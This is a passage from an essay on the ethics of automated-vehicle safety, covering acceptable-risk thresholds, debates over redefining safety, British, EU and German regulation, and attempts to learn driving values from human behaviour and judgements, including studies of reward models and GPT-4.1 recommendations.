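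Standard tests don't help much with the choice. In one from Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, a child dummy emerges from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run at twice that speed. The test also measures how well the car reacts once the dummy appears, and gives no guidance on how much the car should have slowed beforehand. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that such assumptions are beyond the competence of individual developers and should rest on a broad public consensus.

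Better data would help, but it would not remove the ethical judgement. Suppose a survey recorded exactly how often people step out from behind vans and at what distance, and showed that slowing a fleet from 33 to 18 km/h would prevent one serious injury in every million passes along a 100 m row of vans. The slower speed adds about 9 seconds per pass, or roughly 2,500 hours over a million passes. The manufacturer would then know the trade-off, but would still have to decide whether preventing the injury was worth 2,500 hours of other people's time. An economist could estimate what people will pay to avoid injuries, but using that estimate would assume that willingness to pay is the right measure, which is itself an ethical position.

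Graubohm and colleagues report that there is no general agreement on acceptance criteria for automated driving, so engineers who want to look up what society accepts will find little for now. Even if a poll found that most adults were content with 33 km/h, the manufacturer would still need a reason to think that their answer justified the risk to a child who had no say.

British safety engineers often use a different criterion, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, show that engineers can meet it in several ways. They can aim to reduce every risk by a similar amount, or concentrate on the most severe risks and perhaps leave the others unchanged. One team might reduce the risks of the car hitting a hidden pedestrian, having a rear-end collision and scraping a door equally, while another might spend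 nearly all its effort on hidden pedestrians. Both could claim to have met the criterion, so it isn't enough to decide between their designs.

### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner similarly argued in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

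In 1956, another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey need different degrees of confidence that the vaccine is safe. A single declaration that it is safe could not suit both of them, but they could both use the same probability.

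Part of an automated car can follow Jeffrey's advice. Its perception software can report a 26% probability that a shape is a pedestrian, as the unstable network described earlier did. The planner then has to brake or drive on. Suppose that braking for nothing has a cost of 1, to cover the chance of a collision from behind, and that failing to brake for a real pedestrian has a cost of C. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, braking has the lower expected cost when

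p·C > (1 − p)·1, or p > 1/(1 + C).

If C is 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability p exceeds about 0.1%. If C is 100, the threshold is about 1%. If C is 2, the threshold is 33%, so the car would drive on at 26%. The perception software can estimate p from camera images, but not C.

A scientist can leave the decision to someone else. The car could try to do the same by alerting a human, but there is rarely time. Goodall cites American road-design guidance that allows a driver travelling at 100 km/h between 7 and 14 seconds to perceive and react to something unusual. The car could also avoid a sharp threshold by slowing gradually as the probability rises, but the developer would still have to choose how much it slows at each probability. That choice again depends on how bad it is to hit someone compared with causing a delay.

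Jeffrey's reply therefore cannot free the whole car from value judgements, but it suggests a sensible way to design it. If perception software reports only probabilities, developers can keep judgements about how bad each outcome would be in the planner, where other people can find and question them. The separation will not be perfect. Rudner anticipated the reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. In a car, somebody has to decide how much testing is enough before the planner relies on that 26%.

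### Two attempts to redefine safety

Researchers who accept this argument have tried to redefine the basic terms of safety engineering accordingly. Nolte and colleagues in the Braunschweig group start with harm, which they define as the violation of anything stakeholders value. By values they mean standards that guide what people do and that people can rank by importance, such as physical wellbeing and mobility. On this definition, a car that passes the vans at 33 km/h risks harming a child's wellbeing, and one that passes at 10 km/h harms its passengers' mobility. Developers therefore have to weigh excessive caution as a harm, instead of treating it as a commercial inconvenience outside the safety analysis.

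Salem and colleagues keep the usual definition of risk. In their general framework for managing it, they deliberately leave the meaning of harm open so that different stakeholders can apply their own.

Koopman and Widen redefine more of the terms. They replace harm with loss, which covers any adverse outcome, including injury to people or animals, damage to property or the environment, and "negative societal externalities". They define risk as the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is acceptably safe if a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, shows that it meets every safety constraint.

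Having fewer crashes than human drivers can be one of these constraints, but it is not enough by itself. Koopman and Widen describe a driving system that was recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Suppose a study found that rolling through reduced rear-end collisions and so lowered total injuries. If safety meant only lower total risk, the practice would count as an improvement. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, the car would still fail if stakeholders required it to obey the stop sign. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want food that is edible.

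The two approaches often lead to the same verdict. Under both, a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine would be a safety problem, even if it touches nobody. The Braunschweig researchers would ask which values the car violated and whose they were, such as the physical wellbeing of the people waiting for help. Koopman and Widen would record a loss and expect a constraint requiring the car to get out of the way.

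Nolte and colleagues argue that existing definitions of risk already cover more than physical or financial harm, so there was less need for the new definitions. They also think that "loss" describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself, which is the violation of people's needs and values. This second criticism has some force, because calling a blocked road a negative externality doesn't identify who suffered or what they lost, and a developer needs to know both to judge how serious the blockage was.

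Koopman and Widen had already explained that they didn't reinterpret the old terms because companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have an incentive to choose its cheapest reading, so its meaning should be explicit. This seems right about ISO 26262, which mentions only physical injury in its definition of harm. A manufacturer that ignored blocked fire engines could cite that definition in its defence.

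They differ more deeply over trade-offs. Nolte and colleagues expect developers to balance values against each other, whereas Koopman and Widen want every constraint met. Suppose residents require the car to be able to stop for anyone who steps out 2 m ahead, which limits it to 10.5 km/h. If a bus company also requires at least 20 km/h so that its buses aren't held up, no speed satisfies both. Koopman and Widen's definitions don't rank constraints, so somebody has to choose which one to relax. Ranking values would help resolve the conflict, but if developers only balance values, enough small delays could outweigh an injury.

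*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of planning methods, favours priorities. It describes ethical reasoning as turning rigid constraints into ranked objectives, for example by placing the preservation of life above traffic rules. Radiation protection is a precedent for using both approaches. According to Goodall, it requires a justification for exposing people to radiation, then optimises the exposure and limits the dose any individual may receive. Developers could treat the vans similarly by fixing a maximum risk to any pedestrian and balancing speed against caution below it, though they would still have to choose the maximum.

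### Is the claim trivial?

An engineer might accept all of this and ask why it matters. The designer of a kettle also decides how much to spend on preventing scalds. If designing any kettle involves ethical commitments, saying that designing an automated car does too seems to add nothing.

The argument applies even to kettles, and many of the commitments it identifies are uncontroversial. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) discusses benchmarks for emergencies such as another driver cutting in or the vehicle ahead slowing down. It calls these situations "ethically straightforward" because everyone involved benefits from the car's response. Specifying that response involves a choice about harm, but there is little in it to argue about.

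The vans are different because the people involved want different things. A lower speed makes the child safer but delays the passengers. This suggests a more useful version of the claim, that a design choice needs ethical scrutiny when it affects other people's safety and a different choice would leave some people better off and others worse off. Physics determines neither the speed past the vans nor the colour of the seats, but only the speed meets these conditions. So the word "every" is defensible, but the claim is mostly interesting for a smaller group of choices.

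Removing the driver also passes these choices to developers, as in the case of the blocked lane and the solid line. Salem and colleagues explain that makers of driver-assistance systems could use human ability as a stand-in for acceptable risk, as long as the driver could overrule the system or the system acted only when a human could no longer control the situation. For automated driving, nobody has specified a reasonable level of risk, and engineers don't agree on which precautions would achieve it.

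Graubohm and colleagues note that drivers today have to defend their own choice of speed after an accident, whereas the developers of an automated car choose the speed for an entire fleet. Developers also have more time to think. Menon and Alexander point out that people generally forgive a driver who makes the wrong decision in an emergency, unless the driver was negligent. An engineer who made the same decision months earlier in an office may not get the same sympathy.

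### Can anyone verify a broader kind of safety?

The other, more practical objection is that an inspector can check whether a car keeps a 56 m gap, but it is much less clear how to check whether it respects mobility or avoids negative societal externalities. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) already considered the lack of clear, actionable requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems. Adding more kinds of harm to the specification could make this problem worse and could let manufacturers use the vagueness to avoid responsibility.

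Koopman and Widen propose turning broad concerns into specific constraints on behaviour. They suggest requiring a car to pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren and lights on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software estimates. Another possible rule would keep the car off a road where an earlier robotaxi has got stuck. Inspectors could test compliance with both rules. They don't have to verify the definition of loss itself, which is meant to help developers notice what else they need to require.

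Defining safety narrowly doesn't make it fully verifiable either, because developers may still miss some requirements in an open environment. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) calls a safety argument sound when experts in the field judge that its remaining uncertainty is low enough. Experts have to make that judgement even if physical injury is the only harm that counts.

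Some concerns are harder to turn into a test. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department (about 15%) happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and they find this concerning. But the district has some of the city's highest demand for emergency services, so robotaxis there are more likely to meet a fire engine. The share could look unfair relative to the district's population but unremarkable relative to its number of emergency calls. An inspector could calculate either, but somebody would first have to decide which comparison was fair.

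Vagueness is most dangerous when developers add different harms together. If delays and injuries both count towards one total, a manufacturer could speed up its cars, injure slightly more pedestrians and report that overall harm had fallen. Separate limits on injuries and delays would prevent this, and an inspector could check each against the manufacturer's records.

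## The view that law and regulators can make the ethical choices

Somebody has to set a limit on pedestrian injuries before an inspector can check whether it is met. Many lawyers and engineers accept that setting the limit is an ethical choice, and conclude that public bodies should make it and developers should comply. Speed limits already work this way. A legislature that chooses 30 mph for a street instead of 20 accepts a higher number of serious injuries in return for shorter journeys, and carmakers don't have to agree with that choice.

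Much of the case for this view rests on legitimacy. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that elected representatives should set the rules because, unlike carmakers, they are accountable to the public. They also oppose letting the car's owner choose, since a setting that favoured passengers might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Developers told Reed and colleagues that they wanted clear guidance and would rather not make these decisions themselves.

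Common rules also treat people equally. Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards common ethical and safe 'behaviour' standards for automated vehicles*, warn that without common rules each manufacturer will develop its own driving style, so a pedestrian's risk could depend on the make of car. They cite British research that recommends legislation "leaving little room for interpretation", with manufacturers responsible for proving that they comply. Such legislation would also let manufacturers find out before release whether a car was legally acceptable.

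A legitimate procedure gives developers a reason to follow a decision, but it doesn't make the decision right. A country with many drivers and few pedestrians could vote to put most of the risk on pedestrians. Still, a legitimate procedure partly answers the complaint that the child behind the van had no say in the manufacturer's choice of speed, since her parents can at least vote for the people who make the law. This assumes the law contains an answer for developers to follow.

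### What the international rules settle

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver within their operational design domain. Both treat any "overall level of risk" higher than a competent and careful driver's as unreasonable, and prohibit it.

This rules out the average driver as the benchmark and accepts that some risk will remain. The EU regulation also requires vehicles to prioritise protecting human life. But Nolte and colleagues point out that neither regulation defines risk or safety. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer might compare its car with a careful driver by counting crashes, broken traffic rules or disruption to traffic. The EU regulation mentions accident statistics as an example. It also calls for vehicles to adapt to the flow of traffic, but doesn't specify how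 much extra risk a smoother flow can justify.

German law is more precise. At junctions, it requires an automated car to keep a time to collision of more than three seconds, meaning the time before two road users would meet if neither changed course or speed. A vehicle approaching at 50 km/h would have to be more than 42 m away. Manufacturers may use a different figure if they carry out a systematic safety evaluation. A planner can use the three-second figure directly, so its developer doesn't have to decide how small a gap is acceptable.

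Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle a question in advance, from standards such as "due care", which somebody has to apply to each case. The three-second figure is a rule, and it gives developers the certainty they want, but it covers only junctions. Legislators, like engineers, can't list every situation in an open environment that needs a figure, so they also rely on standards, which cover unforeseen situations but give developers less certainty.

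### The British draft

Legislators can leave much of the ethical choice to a minister, as they did in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and the Secretary of State for Transport must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that judgement. The minister must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall than there would be without automated vehicles.

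The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains the draft statement. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier consulted on three possible standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended leaving the decision to the minister. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

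The draft adopts that standard as a minimum. The department considered a higher one but argued that nobody had defined it, that it might go beyond the international rules, and that it would delay vehicles expected to make roads safer. Critics of this trade between stricter safety and earlier benefits can at least read the department's reasons and respond to them. A manufacturer making the same decision privately would not have to explain it.

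The draft sets no numerical target. The department explains that Britain has too few automated vehicles for statistically reliable comparisons, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that some police forces' crash records have been unreliable. It adds that crash figures arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to demand, say, 20% fewer crashes before authorisation, but they don't rule out numerical requirements for how a vehicle behaves, like the German three seconds, which an inspector can check on a test track.

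The draft doesn't give developers a speed for passing the parked vans. Its ten principles require vehicles to respond to hazards "proactively", adapt to road conditions and be considerate around children. They also require vehicles to follow the Highway Code, which gives no figure either. Parliament has delegated the choice to the minister, whose draft leaves the speed to the developer.

### Who may bear more risk

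Principle 6 requires self-driving vehicles to improve road safety for everyone, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This addresses Koopman and Widen's objection that lower total harm can hide greater harm to pedestrians, and makes how risk is shared an official concern.

The wording is weaker than the department's stated aim, which is that safety gains should not come at the expense of any group. In the earlier example, human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Suppose an automated fleet would injure 40 occupants and 21 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 39%, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 5%, so the fleet would not meet the department's aim. Its manufacturer could argue that one more injured pedestrian is not disproportionate when 40 fewer occupants are hurt. A pedestrian could reply that any increase is disproportionate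 for people who get none of the benefit, and the draft gives no ratio for deciding between them.

It doesn't define a group either. If the fleet injured only 15 pedestrians, but the number of children among them rose from two to four, pedestrians as a whole would be safer while children would be in twice as much danger. With such small numbers, a regulator might also need several years of data to tell a real increase from chance.

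The idea behind principle 6 has wide support. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's separate summary of responses to a 2025 call for evidence, reports that 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Some worried that sensors would miss children because they are short, or fail to recognise wheelchair users. The 10% who disagreed argued, among other things, that fairness had nothing to do with road safety or that forthcoming UN rules already covered it. The department received 80 responses, including nine from insurers and eleven from safety and road user groups, but none from a disability group.

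The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. A commentary in the National Law Review called the principles "difficult to object to in principle", which is true partly because they are so general. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology industry's trade body techUK, backs the benchmark and the decision to avoid numerical targets. It also asks for further guidance and for regulators to apply the principles flexibly. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, say their firm asked for firmer wording. The firm wanted the principles to require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, where the draft only has them "seek" to, and thought being "considerate" around vulnerable people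 was too weak a duty.

By mid-October 2026, the department had not published a final text. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

Legitimacy also depends on which public body decides. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examines who may permit driverless passenger services in London. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, complains that central government, rather than Transport for London, dictates the timetable, and welcomes the committee's call for more local accountability. In reply, techUK points to almost a decade of work on the national rules with Parliament, regulators and the public, and argues that local consent works best when it follows those rules. Both sides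 accept that public bodies should decide, but Londoners, who will live with the cars, are only part of the national electorate.

### What two ethics commissions advised

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published guidelines on automated driving. As Papadimitriou and colleagues summarise them, damage to property or animals can be acceptable if it prevents harm to people. Developers should focus on avoiding situations in which the car must choose between people, because standardising such choices is neither feasible nor desirable. In unavoidable crashes, the commission prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but said that those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

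Germany wrote part of this advice into law in 2021. When some harm is unavoidable, an automated vehicle must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option puts human lives at risk, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

That prohibition applies to unavoidable crashes, and extending it to all driving would make little sense. A careful driver slows down more for a five-year-old at the kerb than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run out. Principle 7 of the British draft calls for particular consideration towards children, older adults and disabled people. Using age to decide how cautious to be is very different from using it to decide whom to hit, but the software must still estimate people's ages.

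In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a stricter test for sharing risk than principle 6. Reed and colleagues quote its first recommendation, that automated vehicles should not increase the physical harm to their users or other road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. The fleet that injured 21 pedestrians instead of 20 would fail if the benchmark were today's human drivers. The group also wanted automated vehicles to reduce the disproportionate risk that some road users already face. It proposed no special principles for dilemmas and thought developers should handle them under general ones, such as avoiding harm, respecting human dignity and being fair.

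EU law has followed this advice only in part. The 2022 regulation gives priority to human life, but it defines "unreasonable risk" by the overall level of risk and sets no separate limit for people outside the vehicle. Principle 6 comes closer to the expert group's position, although its use of the word "disproportionate" makes it weaker.

### Does "careful and competent" describe drivers or judge them?

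If "careful and competent" only describes some drivers, developers could find those drivers, measure how they drive and build a car that does the same. The standard would then be a matter of fact. If the phrase is also a judgement that they drive well, somebody has to decide what good driving is before measuring anything.

British criminal law uses the phrase to express a judgement. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what "would be expected of" a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Even if a survey found that nine out of ten drivers passed a row of vans outside a school at 33 km/h, a court could still find that a careful driver would have gone more slowly. Philosophers call words like "careful" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate.

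Regulators have tried to make the standard easier to measure. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers who would qualify to train as driving examiners. Many participants in the British department's public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and participants suggested using the advanced driving test. Principle 10 of the draft requires comparisons with human drivers to use data from drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules.

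Researchers could record how any of these drivers pass parked vans, which would be much better than guessing. But the examiners who wrote the tests decided which habits to reward, so the choice of drivers depends on their judgement. The drivers' speeds would also vary, and if one qualified driver passes the vans at 15 mph and another at 10, the developer must still choose between them. And a human's safe speed may not suit a machine that reacts faster but is worse at recognising a child's foot under a van.

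The benchmark's crash rate is also hard to calculate, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. The Department for Transport supports the draft by citing evidence that Waymo's cars perform better than average drivers, a comparison it rejected as too lenient. The department mentions that one operator also uses an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted as a benchmark, and says this driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

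The department avoids much of this difficulty by testing behaviour. The agency that runs British driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, working with the agency that approves new vehicle types. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This seems plausible for behaviour the tests cover. But a car could pass them all and still handle some untested situation badly, and every car running the same software would repeat the mistake.

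### The American incidents

The US regulator, NHTSA, is taking a similar approach. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for "behavioral competencies" that automated vehicles must show, with tests to measure them. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. NHTSA planned to seek comments from the public and industry first, and hoped to finish before President Trump's current term ends.

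The plans followed several kinds of incident. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, which had led to the recall that NHTSA was already examining. Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Several companies' vehicles had interfered with emergency crews. Morrison called this unacceptable and said that crews don't bring extra people to move a car out of the way.

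The school bus incidents fit the view that law can make the ethical choice. Legislators decided long ago that traffic should wait while children get on and off, and hardly anyone disputes it. Waymo's cars broke that law, so the remedy was better engineering and enforcement. Construction zones are mostly similar, since temporary signs and cones show drivers where to go and how fast.

Emergency scenes are harder to turn into a test. Everyone agrees that a robotaxi shouldn't block a fire engine, but a manufacturer needs to know how soon the car must move and what it may do to get out of the way. If the only space is on the pavement, the car may have to break one rule to comply with another.

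### When following the rule is less safe

The European expert group had recommended considering when automated vehicles might break traffic rules. Reed and colleagues examined two such cases, speeding and driving on the pavement, to find out whether people agreed on the answer. They drew on the Law Commissions' first consultation, which had 178 respondents, and informally asked experts in road safety and automated driving for their views.

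Suppose an automated car is overtaking a lorry that is travelling at 50 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit. The car still has to gain 30 m on the lorry before it can pull in, and another car is coming towards it at 60 mph. At the speed limit, the automated car needs 6.7 seconds to finish, and in that time the two cars close by 360 m. At 70 mph, ignoring the time it takes to speed up, it needs 3.4 seconds, and the two cars close by 195 m. If the oncoming car is 250 m away, the automated car would crash head-on if it finished at the limit, but it could avoid the crash by speeding briefly.

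Some respondents would still prohibit speeding. They argued that the car should not have started overtaking if it needed to speed, or should abandon the attempt. That is sensible advice for a planner, but the oncoming car may have appeared from a side road, and another vehicle may have closed the gap behind the lorry. Opponents of speeding also feared that any tolerance would become the speed limit in practice. Other respondents would let the car exceed the limit slightly in specific cases, perhaps for no more than 5 or 10 seconds.

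A legislature could write that exception into law, but the existing rules don't contain it. Speeding is an offence whatever the driver's reason, and human drivers rely on police officers to overlook minor breaches. An automated car records its own speed continuously, so the police could find every breach. The 2024 Act treats a vehicle as travelling legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. This tolerates some breaches, but doesn't make clear whether a developer may plan one.

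The law on driving on the pavement is more flexible. Driving there is normally an offence, but a driver has a defence if the purpose was to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The Law Commissions found very little case law on what the defence covers. Most respondents would let an automated car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, provided it protected pedestrians and cyclists. A small majority would allow it at low speed to make room for an emergency vehicle, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, mainly because children and elderly or disabled people might not be able to get out of the way.

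The British draft doesn't settle what a robotaxi should do when an ambulance is behind it in a narrow street. Under principle 1, the car should follow the Highway Code, which advises drivers against mounting the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. Under principle 8, it should interact safely with emergency services. The draft lists its principles as considerations for the minister and doesn't rank them. An official could add a rule for ambulances, but the car would still have to judge whether the pavement was clear enough and how much risk to a pedestrian was justified to let the ambulance through.

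Reed and colleagues conclude that legislators can't write an exception for every situation. They want governments to consult the public and then give developers an "ethical goal function", a formula for scoring a car's possible actions. This keeps the choice in public hands, but legislators would have to be much more explicit than they usually are about the value of safety, time and convenience.

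### Leaving it to courts and regulators

Supporters of the legal view can reply that law has never needed complete instructions. Judges have applied the standard of the careful driver to situations that Parliament didn't foresee, and their decisions gradually clarify what the standard requires. Regulators can also refine it by investigating incidents and publishing guidance. The British department expects that the principles could help officials decide whether a vehicle's driving met the standard and whether to impose a sanction.

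This process can produce usable figures. One suggestion in the 2025 call for evidence was that automated vehicles should beat the 1.6-second response time that courts consider reasonable for human drivers. At 33 km/h, a car travels nearly 15 m in that time, compared with less than 5 m if it responds in half a second. The human figure would therefore be too lenient for a machine, but a court or regulator could set a stricter one. The stricter figure might also have more effect than a ruling against a human driver, because a manufacturer can update its whole fleet, while most drivers never hear of the case.

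However, case-by-case refinement has a serious drawback, because a developer must choose the speed past the vans before the first car is on the road, and a court may not consider it until somebody is hurt. Nolte and colleagues note that German courts often have to settle whether the general duty to drive carefully and considerately applies in a particular situation, so relying on that duty at the design stage is a legal risk. A few respondents to the British call for evidence pointed out that case law has never produced an absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, even for human drivers.

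Courts also judge a developer's choice from a single case, such as whether a car that injured a child should have gone more slowly. The same choice of speed affected perhaps a million other journeys on which nobody was hurt and everyone arrived a little earlier. A regulator with records from the whole fleet is better placed to weigh the injury against the time saved.

Regulators can act before anyone is injured if they collect reports of near misses, such as a car braking hard for a child who steps out between two vans. Many respondents to the call for evidence wanted such reports, and some wanted them to be mandatory. Several industry respondents objected that near misses were neither a useful nor a practical measure. Near misses are hard to define, and nobody has comparable figures for human drivers, but without the reports regulators would learn about a bad choice of speed mainly from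 injuries.

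## The view that safe behaviour can be learned from people

Most people drive past parked vans without consulting a figure set by law or a theory of acceptable risk. They slow down outside a school, and slow down more if a ball rolls into the road, but few could write down the rule they follow. Some researchers think machines could learn the same sense of what is safe from people's driving, or from their judgements about driving. Nobody would then have to choose a stopping distance or decide how much delay is acceptable.

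Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that human drivers "often know how to act" in everyday situations where interests conflict, because they can interpret the context and weigh competing considerations. Developers find this hard to put into a formula. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points out that predefined rewards often miss the complexity of human values. Planning software was already moving towards learning in 2024, when Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues reported in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that end-to-end deep learning, which trains networks to go directly from sensor data to driving, was becoming the predominant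 approach.

### Copying recorded driving

The simplest method is imitation. Developers record what drivers saw and what they did, then adjust a network until its proposed paths are as close as possible to the recorded ones:

minimise Σ distance(π(s_i), a_i)

Here s_i is a recorded scene, a_i is the path the driver took, and π(s_i) is the path the network outputs. With enough examples, the network should also output human-like paths in scenes it was not trained on.

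This formula has no term for harm. Suppose drivers pass a row of vans a million times at 33 km/h and injure one child. A network that copies them will learn to pass at 33 km/h, because a single injury barely affects the sum. The recordings show how fast people drove, but not whether they should have driven more slowly.

Imitation also has trouble when several actions are reasonable. If half the drivers wait behind a cyclist and half overtake, the path closest on average to both choices may run between them, too close to the cyclist. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) therefore compares plans with paths that human raters preferred, instead of with the recorded drive. Its 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours of driving, show situations that each make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. The overall score is the mean of eleven category scores, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*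 (2026). Every category therefore counts equally, however serious the possible harm, and a planner can make up for a bad score in one category with good scores in others.

### Fitting a score to people's judgements

Developers can also use people's judgements to train the planner. They show raters two clips, A and B, and ask which shows better driving. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score R so that differences in score predict the raters' choices:

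P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If 70% of raters prefer a clip of a car passing the vans at 18 km/h to one of a car passing at 33 km/h, the slower clip should score about 0.85 higher. The planner then practises, usually in simulation, and learns to drive in ways that earn high scores. Raters only have to recognise better driving, which is much easier than describing it.

However, the score hides disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer the slower car and half strongly prefer the faster one, both clips get the same score, just as they would if nobody cared. The ratings then give the planner no reason to choose either speed, so its choice will depend on something else in its training.

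Some methods also contain values that no rater supplied. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), one user labelled short driving clips as good, unsafe or neutral for two comparison methods. The user did not choose the rewards for these labels, which were fixed in the settings at 10, −1 and 0. A program that adds up these rewards gains more from one good moment than it loses from nine unsafe ones.

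### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied pairwise judgements to crashes that braking can no longer prevent. In their design, a separate program takes over at that point and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. They prepared 200 such situations, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was described by 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction.

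They also wrote a codebook that gives the correct action under each of two moral theories. The utilitarian rule is that the car should hit as few pedestrians as possible, and the rule they call Kantian is that it should always stay on course. A network can follow the second rule without using any information about the situation, so the researchers used it only to check that their training software worked.

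Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, then compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one. Their judgements made up 70% of the weight in the training reward, and basic safety constraints made up the rest. After two million training steps, the network chose the utilitarian action in 17 of the 40 test situations (42.5%). A network trained on a predefined reward, without the human feedback, peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since 90.3% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 40.

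Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the network learned this preference faithfully. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the network never swerved left, although the codebook required it in half of the 200 situations. Reluctance to redirect harm could explain why the network stayed on course, but not why it would swerve to the right and never to the left. A training fault seems at least as likely. One of the paper's captions attributes the result to overfitting, meaning that the reward model learned accidental patterns in the raters' answers.

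The researchers acknowledge that their findings describe only these two raters. Their network chose actions from lists of numbers and never drove a car, even in a simulator. The 42.5% result is poor only by the standard of the utilitarian codebook. If the aim were to do what the raters wanted, the relevant figure would be the network's agreement with them, which the researchers don't report.

### Giving a model reasons in words

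Developers can also describe in ordinary language the reasons that matter in driving and let a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, apply them. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating such reasons changes what a model recommends. In their basic scenario, an automated car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid lines, which prohibit overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty.

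The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an image of the scene and facts such as speeds and distances, then asked whether the car should overtake. In some runs they added 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness. They told the model always to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other reasons against each other. The table shows how often each version chose to overtake in 30 runs.

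| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, and think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, and compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Adding the reasons clearly changed the answers, at least for the two larger versions, but it is less clear why. The researchers always added all 13 reasons together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. They also didn't try an unrelated text of similar length. The instruction to weigh legality against other things may simply have given the model permission to break the rule. The abstract describes a test of whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but in the discussion the researchers write that they don't claim a causal relationship.

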